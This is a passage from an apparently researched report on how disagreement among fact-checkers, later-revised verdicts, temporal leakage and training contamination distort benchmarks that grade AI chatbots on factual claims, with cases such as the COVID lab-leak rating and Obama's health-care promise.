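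The two sites gave the same rating in 521 of these pairs (69.6%) and different ratings in 228 (30.4%). Merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" only reduced the number of differences to 193. The researchers then read all 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference.

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs | Share of the 228 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes has finer categories | 98 | 43% | Snopes can rate a claim "miscaptioned", "scam" or "satire" |
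| The sites focused on different parts of the claim | 59 | 26% | A 21% pay raise for Congress: "false" on Snopes, "mostly false" on PolitiFact |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | 25% | Five people died in the Capitol riot, or only one did |
| The sites published at different times | 13 | 6% | DMX and the vaccine |
| The sites contradicted each other | 1 | 0.4% | Ben Carson on voter fraud |

In the pay-raise case, both sites agreed that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact chose the milder rating because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up.

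The one contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both sites assessed whether Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "mostly true". PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it "mostly false".

On 9 April 2021, Snopes checked a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before suffering a heart attack, and rated it "unproven". PolitiFact rated the same claim "false" on 12 April. Its article cited the Snopes check and mentioned that the claim had been unproven at that time.

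Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to timing, and three days can matter a great deal for a new rumour. The sites may also have differed in how much evidence they required before calling an unsupported rumour false. Either way, a chatbot that answered "not enough evidence" on 10 April would be graded right if the dataset used Snopes's label and wrong if it used PolitiFact's.

### Whether the 227 explained cases still count

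After setting aside the 227 differences they could explain, Lee and colleagues conclude that the sites agree to a high degree. Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, cite the same study as finding 30.4% disagreement. That only one case remained unexplained should reassure someone who wants to know whether fact-checkers contradict each other about the facts. But a dataset maker who copies a rating from one site needs to know whether the other site would have given the same one, and for that purpose the 227 explained differences still count as disagreements.

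For either purpose, the 57 pairs with different claims should never have been compared, and many of the 98 differences in categories are harmless, since a miscaptioned photograph and a false claim about a photograph can be the same thing. The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss, because both sites looked at much the same facts and chose different labels based on which parts of the claim they thought mattered. The Carson contradiction arose in a similar way, from two readings of "anyone". If the 59 don't count as contradictions because they are differences of interpretation, Carson could be excluded for the same reason, and the number of contradictions would then be zero almost by definition.

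Excluding the 57 mismatched pairs leaves 692, and the sites disagreed on 171 of those, or 25%. Also excluding disagreements that come from differences in categories leaves 73, or 11%. For a grader who has to use one site's labels, a figure between 11% and 25% is more useful than 30.4% or one in 749.

The 25% may be too low, because the researchers read only the 228 pairs with different ratings. A quarter of those pairs turned out to be about different claims, as did about a quarter of the pairs the matching software produced when they tested it on Lim's hand-labelled data. If the same was true of the 521 pairs with identical ratings, about 130 of those agreements were between ratings of different claims, which is plausible because both sites rate most claims false. Removing the mismatches from both groups would leave about 171 differences among 562 real pairs, bringing the rate back to 30%.

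### Professionals rating the same news articles

Published fact-checks can be compared only on claims that two organisations both chose to check. Researchers can avoid this limit by hiring professionals to assess the same material. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to assess 207 articles. The articles came from a set that Facebook's algorithms had selected because they were about civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or misleading, or were spreading widely. The fact-checkers could spend up to 30 minutes researching each article. After a trial on 20 articles, which they discussed with the researchers, they worked without communicating with each other.

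All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. On average, two fact-checkers therefore agreed about 63% of the time (49.3% plus a third of 42.0%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. On a finer accuracy score, their ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, with 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the discussions after the trial had revealed reasoned differences, and the ratings of four professional journalists who assessed the same articles correlated at a similar 0.67.

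For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) hired professional fact-checkers from leading national outlets to label articles at most two days old, a task close to that of a chatbot asked about breaking news. Usually five fact-checkers rated each article "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine", and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. The most common answer became the label, which left 16 of 155 articles (about 10%) indeterminate in the first experiment. In VeriTaS, which is built from published fact-checks, 0.4% of claims are indeterminate.

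Disagreement among fact-checkers affected the results of the study by Aslett and colleagues, which found that people who searched online to evaluate a false article became more likely to believe it. They repeated the analysis using only labels that would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect pointed the same way, but on the main measure it was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Some of the lost significance must come from having fewer articles. But the effect also seemed weaker for the articles that fact-checkers most firmly agreed were false, so the choice of labels may have mattered too.

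### Experts with a shared standard or shared evidence

One way to try to remove the disagreement is to give experts a common rulebook. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI did this when testing how well AI systems answer questions about politics and current events. Specialists with fact-checking experience judged individual claims from AI answers, using the date of each answer to decide what information counted. Under the rules, they labeled a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" otherwise, even if it was ambiguous or legitimately disputed.

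On about 300 test claims, the experts' agreement about truth was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is interpreted much like kappa. In the same project, agreement was 0.83 on the type of source an answer cited and 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral. The experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth, but they judged neutrality with a detailed flowchart, while for truth they had to decide for themselves what counted as a clear contradiction.

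Wilde and colleagues also recorded the experts' reasons, and most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly describe the UN Security Council's structure as having a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts who know of the same government statements can still disagree about whether those statements justify saying "most states".

A more senior fact-checker settled the disputed labels, but even those labels were open to question. Senior reviewers checked more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was either right or had found a real technical problem. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some were still in force. Scoring the AI judge against the expert labels would have counted all of these disagreements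 as its errors.

In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts assessed health claims from Reddit, each with the same instructions and the same ten summaries of clinical trials. They discussed their disagreements between rounds, but in the third and last round their kappa for the overall verdict was only 0.124.

The kappa of 0.124 makes the disagreement sound worse than it was. The round had only five claims, and for three of them all five experts said that none of the trials was relevant. They used that label in 20 of their 25 judgements, so two experts choosing at random in the same proportions would agree at least 64% of the time. With chance agreement that high, a kappa of 0.124 means they agreed roughly 70% of the time. Joseph and colleagues warn against generalising from these results.

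The reasons the experts disagreed are more informative than how often they did. One Reddit user wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which the experts interpreted as anything from easing menstrual symptoms to skipping menstruation. Another wrote that pineapple juice was good for sinus problems. If this meant relief within days, it was false, but one expert might consider it a minor exaggeration and another harmful advice. In discussion, the experts often accepted each other's explanations but kept their own labels.

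### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Who chose the material | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim's 2017 draft | Both fact-checking sites | Ratings on a five-point scale | Kappa 0.52 |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Both sites | Severity of statements already found at fault | Correlation 0.45 |
| Lee and colleagues | Both sites | Original ratings | 69.6% identical |
| Allen and colleagues | Facebook's algorithms | Categories for whole articles | Kappa 0.38 |
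| Aslett and colleagues | Researchers, by popularity | Three categories for new articles | Kappa 0.42 |
| Wilde and colleagues | Researchers, from AI answers | True or false | Alpha 0.39 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Researchers, from Reddit | Six labels for health claims | Kappa 0.12 |

The numbers in the last column are on different scales, and kappa also changes with the mix of labels. But agreement tends to be lower where the professionals did not choose what they assessed. Fact-checkers favour claims they can settle, and when two sites publish on the same claim, both have chosen it. The hired professionals had to give an answer for every item. Their results are probably the better guide to the questions people ask a chatbot, since users also ask about claims that a newsroom wouldn't take on.

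Published fact-checks are also not fully independent. PolitiFact's writer had read the Snopes article on DMX before publishing. The two ratings still differed, but reading a colleague's argument will more often make two verdicts agree than differ. The fact-checkers whom Allen and colleagues hired had no colleague's argument to read after the trial.

Across all these designs, professionals seldom disagreed about plain facts. They disagreed about what a claim meant, which part of it mattered, and how much inaccuracy makes it false. These disagreements are less of a problem for readers of fact-checks, who get the explanation along with the rating, than for automated grading of AI systems, where usually only the rating is available.

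### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Suppose that a test has two labels, "true" and "false". Each gold label is right with probability *q*, the system is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The system's answer matches the label if both are right, or if both are wrong, because with only two options two wrong answers are the same answer. So:

measured accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

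| System's real accuracy | Measured, if 90% of labels are right | Measured, if 80% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% |

The top row shows the maximum expected score. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% against the better labels, which are 90% right. Label errors also narrow the gaps between systems' scores. If a fraction *q* of the labels are right, each point of real accuracy adds only 2*q* − 1 points to the score, so with labels that are 80% right, a five-point lead shrinks to three. Detecting the smaller lead takes at least 2.8 times as many claims.

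If an evaluator knows *q*, they can work backwards to the real accuracy:

*p* = (measured accuracy + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1)

The rate at which fact-checkers agree gives a rough estimate of how often each is right. Two fact-checkers who are each right with probability *q*, and who err independently, will agree on a share *q*² + (1 − *q*)² of claims. If they agree on 80%, each is right about 89% of the time. The majority verdict of three such fact-checkers would be right about 96% of the time, which is a strong argument for paying for more than one label per claim. Allen and colleagues found some evidence that this works in practice. The average rating of their three fact-checkers correlated at 0.81 with the average rating of their four journalists, higher than the typical correlation between two individuals in either group. The researchers caution against using a single fact-checker's ratings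 as ground truth for training models.

### Where independence fails

These calculations assume that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, which is often false. If a labeller and a chatbot had both trusted Reuters on the day of the blackout, they would have made the same error, and the chatbot's answer would have been marked correct.

If a system is right on 95% of claims and the labels are right on 90%, the system's measured accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It is 85% if the system and the labels are never wrong on the same claim, and 95% if the labels are also wrong on every claim the system gets wrong. A system that finds the fact-check and repeats its rating will score 100%, ten points more than a system that is always right. A score well above the estimated accuracy of the labels should therefore make an evaluator suspicious.

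Errors can also coincide because some claims are hard for everyone. Allen and colleagues asked groups of ordinary people to rate the 207 articles from the headline and opening lines. Consider pairs of articles, one that most fact-checkers had rated true and one that they had not. The crowd rated the first higher about 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous about the articles, but only 74% to 78% of the time when they had disagreed. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the crowd or the labels were worse on the disputed articles.

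Shared difficulty doesn't have to change a score much, though. Suppose the system and the labels are both always right on the easy half of the claims, and on the other half the system is right 90% of the time and the labels 80%. Their overall accuracies are still 95% and 90%, and the measured accuracy is 87% instead of 86%. Shared sources and shared habits of judgement can distort the score more.

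A system trained on PolitiFact's ratings can learn where PolitiFact draws the line between "half true" and "mostly false". It will then outscore an equally well-informed system that draws the line where the Washington Post does. Similarly, NewsBench's rule that doubtful claims count as true favours lenient systems over strict ones.

NewsBench's AI judge may also share errors with one of the systems it graded. Its judge for factual claims runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was one of the four systems. The judge found at least one false claim in 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers, against 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 42.9% for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 may well be the most accurate of the four, but a judge built on the same model is likely to share some of its errors and miss them, which would widen the gap.

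Another limit of the formula, which better sampling cannot fix, is that *q* only makes sense if each claim has a right answer. Whether "most states" criticise the Security Council may depend on a threshold that nobody has set. If three experts out of five call such a claim true, a grader learns more from the recorded split than from a verdict of "true".

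## Fact-checks whose verdict was later changed

Fact-checkers sometimes change a published rating. An AI verdict that matched the original gold label then no longer matches, even though the verdict itself is the same. Whether it should now be marked wrong depends on why the rating changed.

### Four reasons a label changes

A fact-checker may change a verdict because new evidence comes out or because they find a mistake in the original work. The world may also change, so that a claim that was true becomes false, or the checker may decide that the claim means something else.

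New evidence is easy to confuse with a change in the world. Holan (2021), in *Can COVID-19 uncertainty be fact-checked?*, recalls that health authorities called masks unnecessary at the beginning of the pandemic and later changed their advice. The claim "Health authorities say masks are unnecessary" was therefore true at first and false later. But the change in advice did not affect whether "Masks do nothing to slow the virus" was true, since only the evidence about that claim had changed.

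| Cause | What changed | Was the first verdict unreasonable when given? |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | What anyone could know about the claim | Not for this reason alone |
| Error by the checker | Somebody noticed the mistake | Usually |
| Change in the world | Whether the sentence is true | No, and the old label is still right for its own date |
| New reading | What the checker takes the claim to mean | Only if the first reading was a strange one |

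When new evidence changes a verdict, the first verdict was justified only if the checker was no more confident than the earlier evidence allowed. Snopes rated the rumour about DMX's vaccine "unproven", and a later finding that it was false would not have made that rating a mistake. Saying that the evidence rules something out is a stronger claim than calling it unproven.

### The claim that the COVID-19 virus was made in a laboratory

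On 15 September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the COVID-19 virus was "not from nature" but "a man-made virus created in the lab". The next day, in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) rated this claim "pants on fire", the lowest of PolitiFact's six ratings. Funke's main argument was that altering the virus would have left signs in its genome, and that biologists who analysed the genome that March had found none. Funke concluded that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation.

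PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database on 17 May 2021. Its editors wrote in a note that their sources had included researchers who asserted that the virus could not have been manipulated, and that this assertion was "now more widely disputed". They considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", pending a more thorough review. In August 2026 the page still described that review as pending.

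New evidence about the virus does not seem to have prompted this decision. Two events often mentioned in accounts of the lab-leak debate happened too late to explain the decision. According to Poynter (2021), the Wall Street Journal reported on 23 May that three workers at the Wuhan lab had sought hospital care in November 2019, and President Biden announced on 26 May that US intelligence was considering both an animal origin and a lab accident. Adam Rogers, a journalist quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, wrote in 2021 that the evidence on a lab leak had not changed since the spring of 2020 and had always been incomplete.

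Scientists' public statements had changed. On 14 May, 18 prominent biologists published a letter in *Science* calling for an investigation of both natural and laboratory origins. PolitiFact published a long report, *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus* (Kim and Kertscher, 2021), on the day of the withdrawal. It describes the letter and also an objection to the genetic argument, that some very skilled forms of manipulation leave no telltale signs. If that is right, a genome without such signs is some evidence against engineering but can't rule it out.

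That objection did not depend on any 2021 discovery, so the original rating seems to have been at least partly a mistake. Funke had good grounds for writing that nothing supported Yan's claim, but not for writing that the genome ruled it out. But the biologists had themselves written that their analyses "clearly show" the virus was not a laboratory construct, and a reporter with a one-day deadline is in a poor position to overrule them.

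Yan had claimed that someone made the virus. Funke's original article left open the possibility that a natural virus had escaped from a lab, for instance after a researcher caught it while collecting samples. But Fox News' *Fact-checkers in 'embarrassing position' after lab leak theory about-face* treated the changed verdict as a concession about lab leaks in general.

On the same day, PolitiFact added almost the same note to another fact-check and kept its rating. In *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 'creation'*, Kim (2021) had rated as "false" a headline on the site WorldNetDaily, "New evidence ties COVID-19 creation to research funded by Fauci". Anthony Fauci headed the US government's infectious-disease institute, which had paid for some research at the Wuhan lab. The rating holds up well as a verdict on whether there was new evidence. But in their note, the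 editors restated the claim as an assertion that research funded by Fauci had created the virus.

That version is harder to call false, because the editors had just conceded that it was disputed whether anyone made the virus. They needed separate evidence that this particular research had not produced it. Kim had some from the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who said that the virus in one paper from the project was genetically too different to have led to the pandemic, but that covers only one paper. PolitiFact may also have wanted stronger proof for an accusation against a named person, which would be sensible, but the two labels don't show that.

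### Where the official assessments stand

The laboratory claim has had no equivalent of the expert panel's report on the Iberian blackout. The nearest is the report that a 27-member advisory group to the World Health Organization published on 27 June 2025. The group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). But China had not shared hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group had also not seen other governments' intelligence reports, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The group wrote that the virus's origins "will remain inconclusive" until more data arrive.

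The US government now takes a different position. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin of COVID. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*.

DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, reviewed the documents and found no intelligence assessment that reached this conclusion and no US-funded virus that had become the pandemic virus. DiResta considers both a laboratory accident and a natural origin plausible. According to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, some US intelligence agencies have low to moderate confidence in an accidental leak. Virologists who study the question are much less divided and mostly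 favour an animal origin. One of them, Michael Worobey, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first cases would cluster around the Wuhan market by coincidence after a lab leak.

In December 2026, a dataset maker could therefore cite the WHO as an official source for an unsettled origin, or the White House for a leak. The WHO's position is better supported, because its advisers explained what information they lacked, while the American documents do not support the certainty of their headline. For Yan's claim, which requires that someone made the virus, "not enough evidence" still seems the right label.

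It may stay that way. More records could come out. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), written for the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that a retired CIA officer disputes ODNI's position that it cannot release more. But according to notes of a 2021 briefing that DiResta cites, Fauci worried that China's rapid clean-up of the market could have destroyed key evidence. If it did, releasing more records would not recover that evidence, and an evaluator who waits for a final label might never get one.

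### A promise rated before anyone could test it

Barack Obama repeatedly promised Americans that under his health insurance reform, "if you like your health care plan, you can keep it." PolitiFact judged versions of this promise over five years.

| Date | PolitiFact's judgement | What there was to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | "True" | A candidate's proposal |
| 2009 | "Half true" | Legislation that Congress had not yet passed |
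| 2012 | "Half true" | A law that had not fully taken effect |
| 12 December 2013 | "Lie of the Year" | Cancellation letters to about 4 million people |

Reason's *PolitiFact's 2013 Lie of the Year Was Half True in 2012* quotes the rationale for the 2008 rating, which was that Obama was accurately describing his plan. Anyone could check that immediately by reading the plan. By 2013 circumstances had changed, and PolitiFact was also reading the sentence differently, as a promise about what would happen to people's insurance. Nobody could fully test that promise until the law took effect.

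PolitiFact (2013) explained that it had twice rated Obama's promise "half true" because the law left parts of the insurance market alone but did not guarantee that people could keep their plans. This verdict was fair in 2009 but harder to defend in 2012, because the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, had acknowledged in June 2010 that some plans would disappear under new rules. Most insured people could still expect to keep their plans, but Obama had made the promise without that qualification. After the cancellation letters went out, Holan (2013), in *PolitiFact names its 2013 Lie of the Year*, called the promise impossible to keep.

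Reason took the award as a sign that PolitiFact's real-time judgements were not very trustworthy. The White House spokesman, Jay Carney, pointed out that the award did not fit "past characterizations of the same statement", as WUSF (2013) reported. But PolitiFact had not withdrawn its earlier ratings, and many conservative readers complained to PolitiFact about that. Under its published principles, a rating depends on when someone made a statement and what information was available then. The judgements in the table are separate verdicts on the same promise at different dates, and the last was an award rather than a rating on the usual scale.

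In November 2013, PolitiFact gave a "pants on fire" rating to a different claim, Obama's statement that the promise had always applied only to plans that had not changed since the law passed. PolitiFact found 37 occasions on which he had made the promise without any caveat. A reporter could check this claim against transcripts right away because it was about Obama's past words.

A dataset of PolitiFact ratings can therefore contain almost the same sentence twice, rated "true" once and "half true" once, with neither label out of date. If a dataset maker treats the two as duplicates and keeps only the newer label, a correct verdict on the 2008 proposal will be counted as an error.

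### How fact-checkers record a correction

The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute, certifies fact-checking organisations. Its code of principles requires members to publish a corrections policy and explain how they handle mistakes serious enough to change a conclusion. They must also correct mistakes openly and try to ensure that people who used the original work see the correction.

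If a mistake puts a rating in doubt, PolitiFact's policy is to bring back the panel of editors that decides ratings. If the panel changes the rating, PolitiFact rewrites the article and explains the change at the top. Snopes's policy is to note and explain in the article any change of rating, whatever the reason.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often fact-checkers change their ratings. Fox News mentions that RealClearPolitics examined other fact-checks that PolitiFact had archived, but examples alone don't give a rate. Status changes in Community Notes, the notes that users attach to posts on X, would be easier to count because X publishes their history. For fact-checks, a researcher could download every page used in an old dataset again and compare the current ratings with the recorded ones, which would find the changes but not always the reasons.

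A count of changed verdicts would also miss most ratings that later evidence has contradicted. PolitiFact rates a claim on the information available when it was made, so it has no reason to change a rating that was sound when published. Fact-checkers also rarely revisit an old claim unless somebody complains or the story returns to the news, so a rating may be unchanged only because nobody has rechecked it.

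### Why a downloaded dataset keeps the old label

When a fact-checker corrects a verdict on its web page, the dataset copies that researchers have already downloaded still contain the old one. Dataset makers also have a good reason not to update the labels, because if the labels kept changing, nobody could compare a system tested this year with one tested last year.

A dataset's label for the claim about the man-made virus depends on when and how the data was collected. Someone who copied PolitiFact's ratings between September 2020 and May 2021 would have recorded the claim as "pants on fire". Someone who copied the database in June 2021 would not have found the claim at all. Someone who collected the articles today and searched their text for a ruling could get "pants on fire" again, because the original address now leads to Funke's archived article, which still ends with the old ruling.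 None of the three datasets would record the editors' current view that the claim is unsupported and in dispute, which is not one of PolitiFact's six ratings.

A version record would solve this by adding each new label and keeping the old ones. For this claim, it would need to contain roughly the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and reference time | "A man-made virus created in the lab", 15 September 2020 |
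| First label | "Pants on fire", from 16 September 2020 to 17 May 2021 |
| Second label | "Unsupported by evidence and in dispute", from 17 May 2021 |
| Reason the checker gave | Experts now dispute that the genome rules out manipulation |
| Cause, as the dataset maker judges it | Mainly an error (too much certainty) |
| Evidence and article text | A saved copy for each label |
| Open questions | PolitiFact's review |

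The dates let an evaluator recover the label that stood on any given day. Identifying the cause of a change takes judgement, and two people might disagree about it, but without the cause an evaluator can't tell which verdicts the change discredits.

### How 30 reversals can change a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 claims and fact-checkers later reverse their verdicts on 30 of them. System A matches all 30 original verdicts, and system B matches all 30 revised ones. Each system matches 800 of the other 970 verdicts.

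| | Score with the old labels | Score with the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 83% | 80% |
| System B | 80% | 83% |

A leads by three points before the revision and trails by three after it, a swing of six points from changing 3% of the labels. A significance test would not have revealed the problem, because it accounts for chance in which claims were sampled but assumes the labels are correct. If the systems were right on the same 800 claims, they differed only on the 30 whose labels were reversed, and under either set of labels all 30 differences favoured the same system. The probability of two equally good systems producing that result by chance is about two in a billion.

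Whether the new ranking is better depends on why the verdicts changed and what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose that 10 of the reversals came from new evidence, 10 from checkers' errors and 10 from changes in the world, and that the evaluator wants to know what was true on each claim's original date. The old labels are still right for the 10 claims where the world changed, so A gets those 10 right and B gets the other 20 right. B then leads by one point, 82% to 81%, instead of three.

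If the evaluator wants to know which verdicts were reasonable given the evidence at the time, A should also get credit for the 10 claims where new evidence came out later, provided the earlier evidence supported the old labels. A then leads by 82% to 81%. If B's developer built it after the revision, B may have learned the new labels in training. This example is extreme, since real systems would split the 30 claims between them, but the leading systems on a test are often only a point or two apart.

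### VitaminC and evidence that changes

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its pages, which makes it a good source of facts that have changed. In 2021, Tal Schuster, Adam Fisch and Regina Barzilay used it to build VitaminC, a dataset that tests whether a system changes its verdict when the evidence changes. They collected more than 100,000 revisions in which an editor had altered a fact, and added artificial revisions to reach over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs.

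If an editor changes the death toll of an accident from 12 to 20, the claim "More than 15 people died" is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one. A system gets the claim with each sentence separately and has to give a different answer each time. It can't succeed by reading only the claim, as Schuster had found systems could do with FEVER, or by relying on a death toll it memorized in training. Training on such pairs also improved accuracy by about 10% on tests designed to trick fact-checking systems.

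VitaminC is easier than judging live news in one important way, because the system always receives the sentence it should use and never has to find out that a newer version exists. A system could get every pair right and still have repeated the false Reuters story about the blackout, since it would have been following the evidence it was given.

The labels also don't distinguish between causes of a change. An editor might have changed a death toll from 12 to 20 because more of the injured had died, because investigators had found more bodies, or because the first editor had misread the source. Writing 12 was a mistake only in the last case.

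## Grading a verdict by the evidence available on its date

In most tests other than VitaminC, the system has to search for its evidence, and a search run today can return pages that did not exist when the claim was new. To test a chatbot on the solar theory of the Iberian blackout as if it were still 2 May 2025, an evaluator has to keep the chatbot from seeing ENTSO-E's final report, news coverage of that report, and every fact-check that cites it. If the chatbot sees any of these, the test suffers from temporal leakage, the use of evidence from after the simulated date. The report may also be in the chatbot's training data, and a search filter cannot correct for that.

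### When the fact-check is the first counter-evidence

Leakage is hard to avoid because the best evidence against a false claim often appears only after someone has checked it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) sets two requirements for the evidence in a realistic test. The evidence must be sufficient, meaning that a person could justify the verdict from it, and unleaked, meaning that it contains nothing that did not exist until someone had verified the claim.

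For many claims, it is difficult to find evidence that is both sufficient and unleaked. One example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had written that vaccine production would spare the sharks, because nobody had a reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines relied on squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Their article then became the counter-evidence, but including it in a test leaks their verdict, and the evidence that remains without it may be insufficient.

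Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes had checked 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that could not be settled from text alone, such as those about doctored images. The fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the other 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 cases, they first had to find out what the claim was based on, such as a misread law or a satirical article. A system that searches for pages contradicting the claim's wording would miss most of these.

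The researchers then surveyed 16 datasets. Six contained no real misinformation, because their makers had written or reworded the false claims so that evidence against them would exist. None of the other ten met both requirements. Two had sufficient evidence, but it was leaked because it came from the fact-check itself. Five had unleaked evidence that did not justify the verdict, and three met neither requirement.

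MultiFC, the collection of claims from 26 fact-checking sites, was one of those three. Its evidence came from Google searches run long after the claims first appeared. Glockner and colleagues flagged claims whose search results included pages from fact-checking sites or phrases discussing whether a claim was true. This flagged 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. When they checked samples by hand, 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones had leaked evidence, which suggests that about 77% of the false claims did.

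To see whether systems exploit the leaks, the researchers trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict verdicts from the search results without seeing the claim. It was right on 59% of the PolitiFact claims for which they had found leaked evidence and 23% of the rest. When BERT also had the claim, its accuracy stayed at 59% on the first group and rose only to 26% on the second. The two groups could differ in other ways, so the researchers also tested the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence, and the leaks still mattered. BERT had mostly learned to recognise that somebody had already debunked a claim, which doesn't help when a rumour is too new for anyone to have done so.

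### Gaps in a date-restricted search

To keep out later evidence, Schlichtkrull and colleagues set the search tool for AVeriTeC's annotators to hide every page published after the claim. They call their guarantee against leakage approximate, for two reasons. If an annotator could not find the date of the claim, the cutoff became the date of the fact-check. A journalist may take several days to write one, so reporting from those days could get in. The filter also relies on Google's estimate of when a page appeared, which is sometimes wrong.

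In the development set, about 6% of the answers came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. With more than two answers per claim, these answers could affect as many as one claim in six. Some are legitimate evidence rather than temporal leakage, such as a Snopes article that had already debunked a rumour when a politician repeated it. But an earlier fact-check makes a claim much easier to judge, so an evaluator who wants to know how a system handles unchecked claims should score previously checked claims separately.

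Schlichtkrull and colleagues also put the newest claims in the test set, so that a model whose training data ended earlier could not have read about them. This safeguard no longer works, because the last test claims date from December 2021 and any recent model has been trained on later text.

### How much a published fact-check can change a score

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2026), DeVerna, Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Without help the models did poorly, and versions that reason at length before answering did little better. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though the fact-checks were online. When the researchers supplied PolitiFact's summaries through a curated database, the models' macro-F1 rose by 233% on average.

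Macro-F1 is a common alternative to accuracy when some labels are rare. For each label, it combines precision *P* (how often the system is right when it uses the label) with recall *R* (how many of the claims with that label it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these values over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

DeVerna and colleagues studied what would make chatbots more reliable, and their result is good evidence that a chatbot should consult existing fact-checks. But the higher score would be nearly worthless as a measure of how well a model judges an unsettled claim, because the models were reading a summary from the organisation that had issued the labels. Ordinary search had only a weak effect, which also matters for evaluators because an open web search leaks only what the system finds. Systems that search better therefore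 gain more from the leak, and a ranking on such a test can end up measuring which system is best at finding the fact-check.

### Claims newer than the model's training

A model may have learned the test claims or their answers in training. This contamination calls for a different remedy, such as testing on new claims, which Rothermel and colleagues keep adding to VeriTaS. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well new claims prevent contamination, using 901 English-language claims from fact-checks published in the last quarter of 2025.

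For each claim, a model wrote a fact-checking article from memory. A second model extracted the pieces of evidence from this article and from the professional fact-checker's article. He et al. paired the two sets of evidence to match as closely as possible, then averaged the similarity over all the professional's evidence, counting unmatched pieces as zero. They repeated this with three similarity measures, one based on wording and two on meaning. They called a claim potentially contaminated for the first model if it passed the threshold on all three.

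This applied to 17.09% to 29.30% of the claims, depending on the model. Some were new fact-checks of old facts. In December 2025, for example, a claim circulated that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which Scarborough had done in 2022. Others required combining two old facts. A post said that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, but he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

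Neither example involves temporal leakage, because a careful person could have used the same facts on the day. He et al. count them as contamination because the model can skip the search for evidence, which is the skill they want to test. Their definition is broad enough that 23% of the claims counted as contaminated for GPT-4o-mini, even though its training data ended in October 2023, two years before the claims. The figure for GPT-5.2, whose data ran to August 2025, was 17%. GPT-4o-mini cannot have read these fact-checks, so its matches must come from background knowledge and good guesses.

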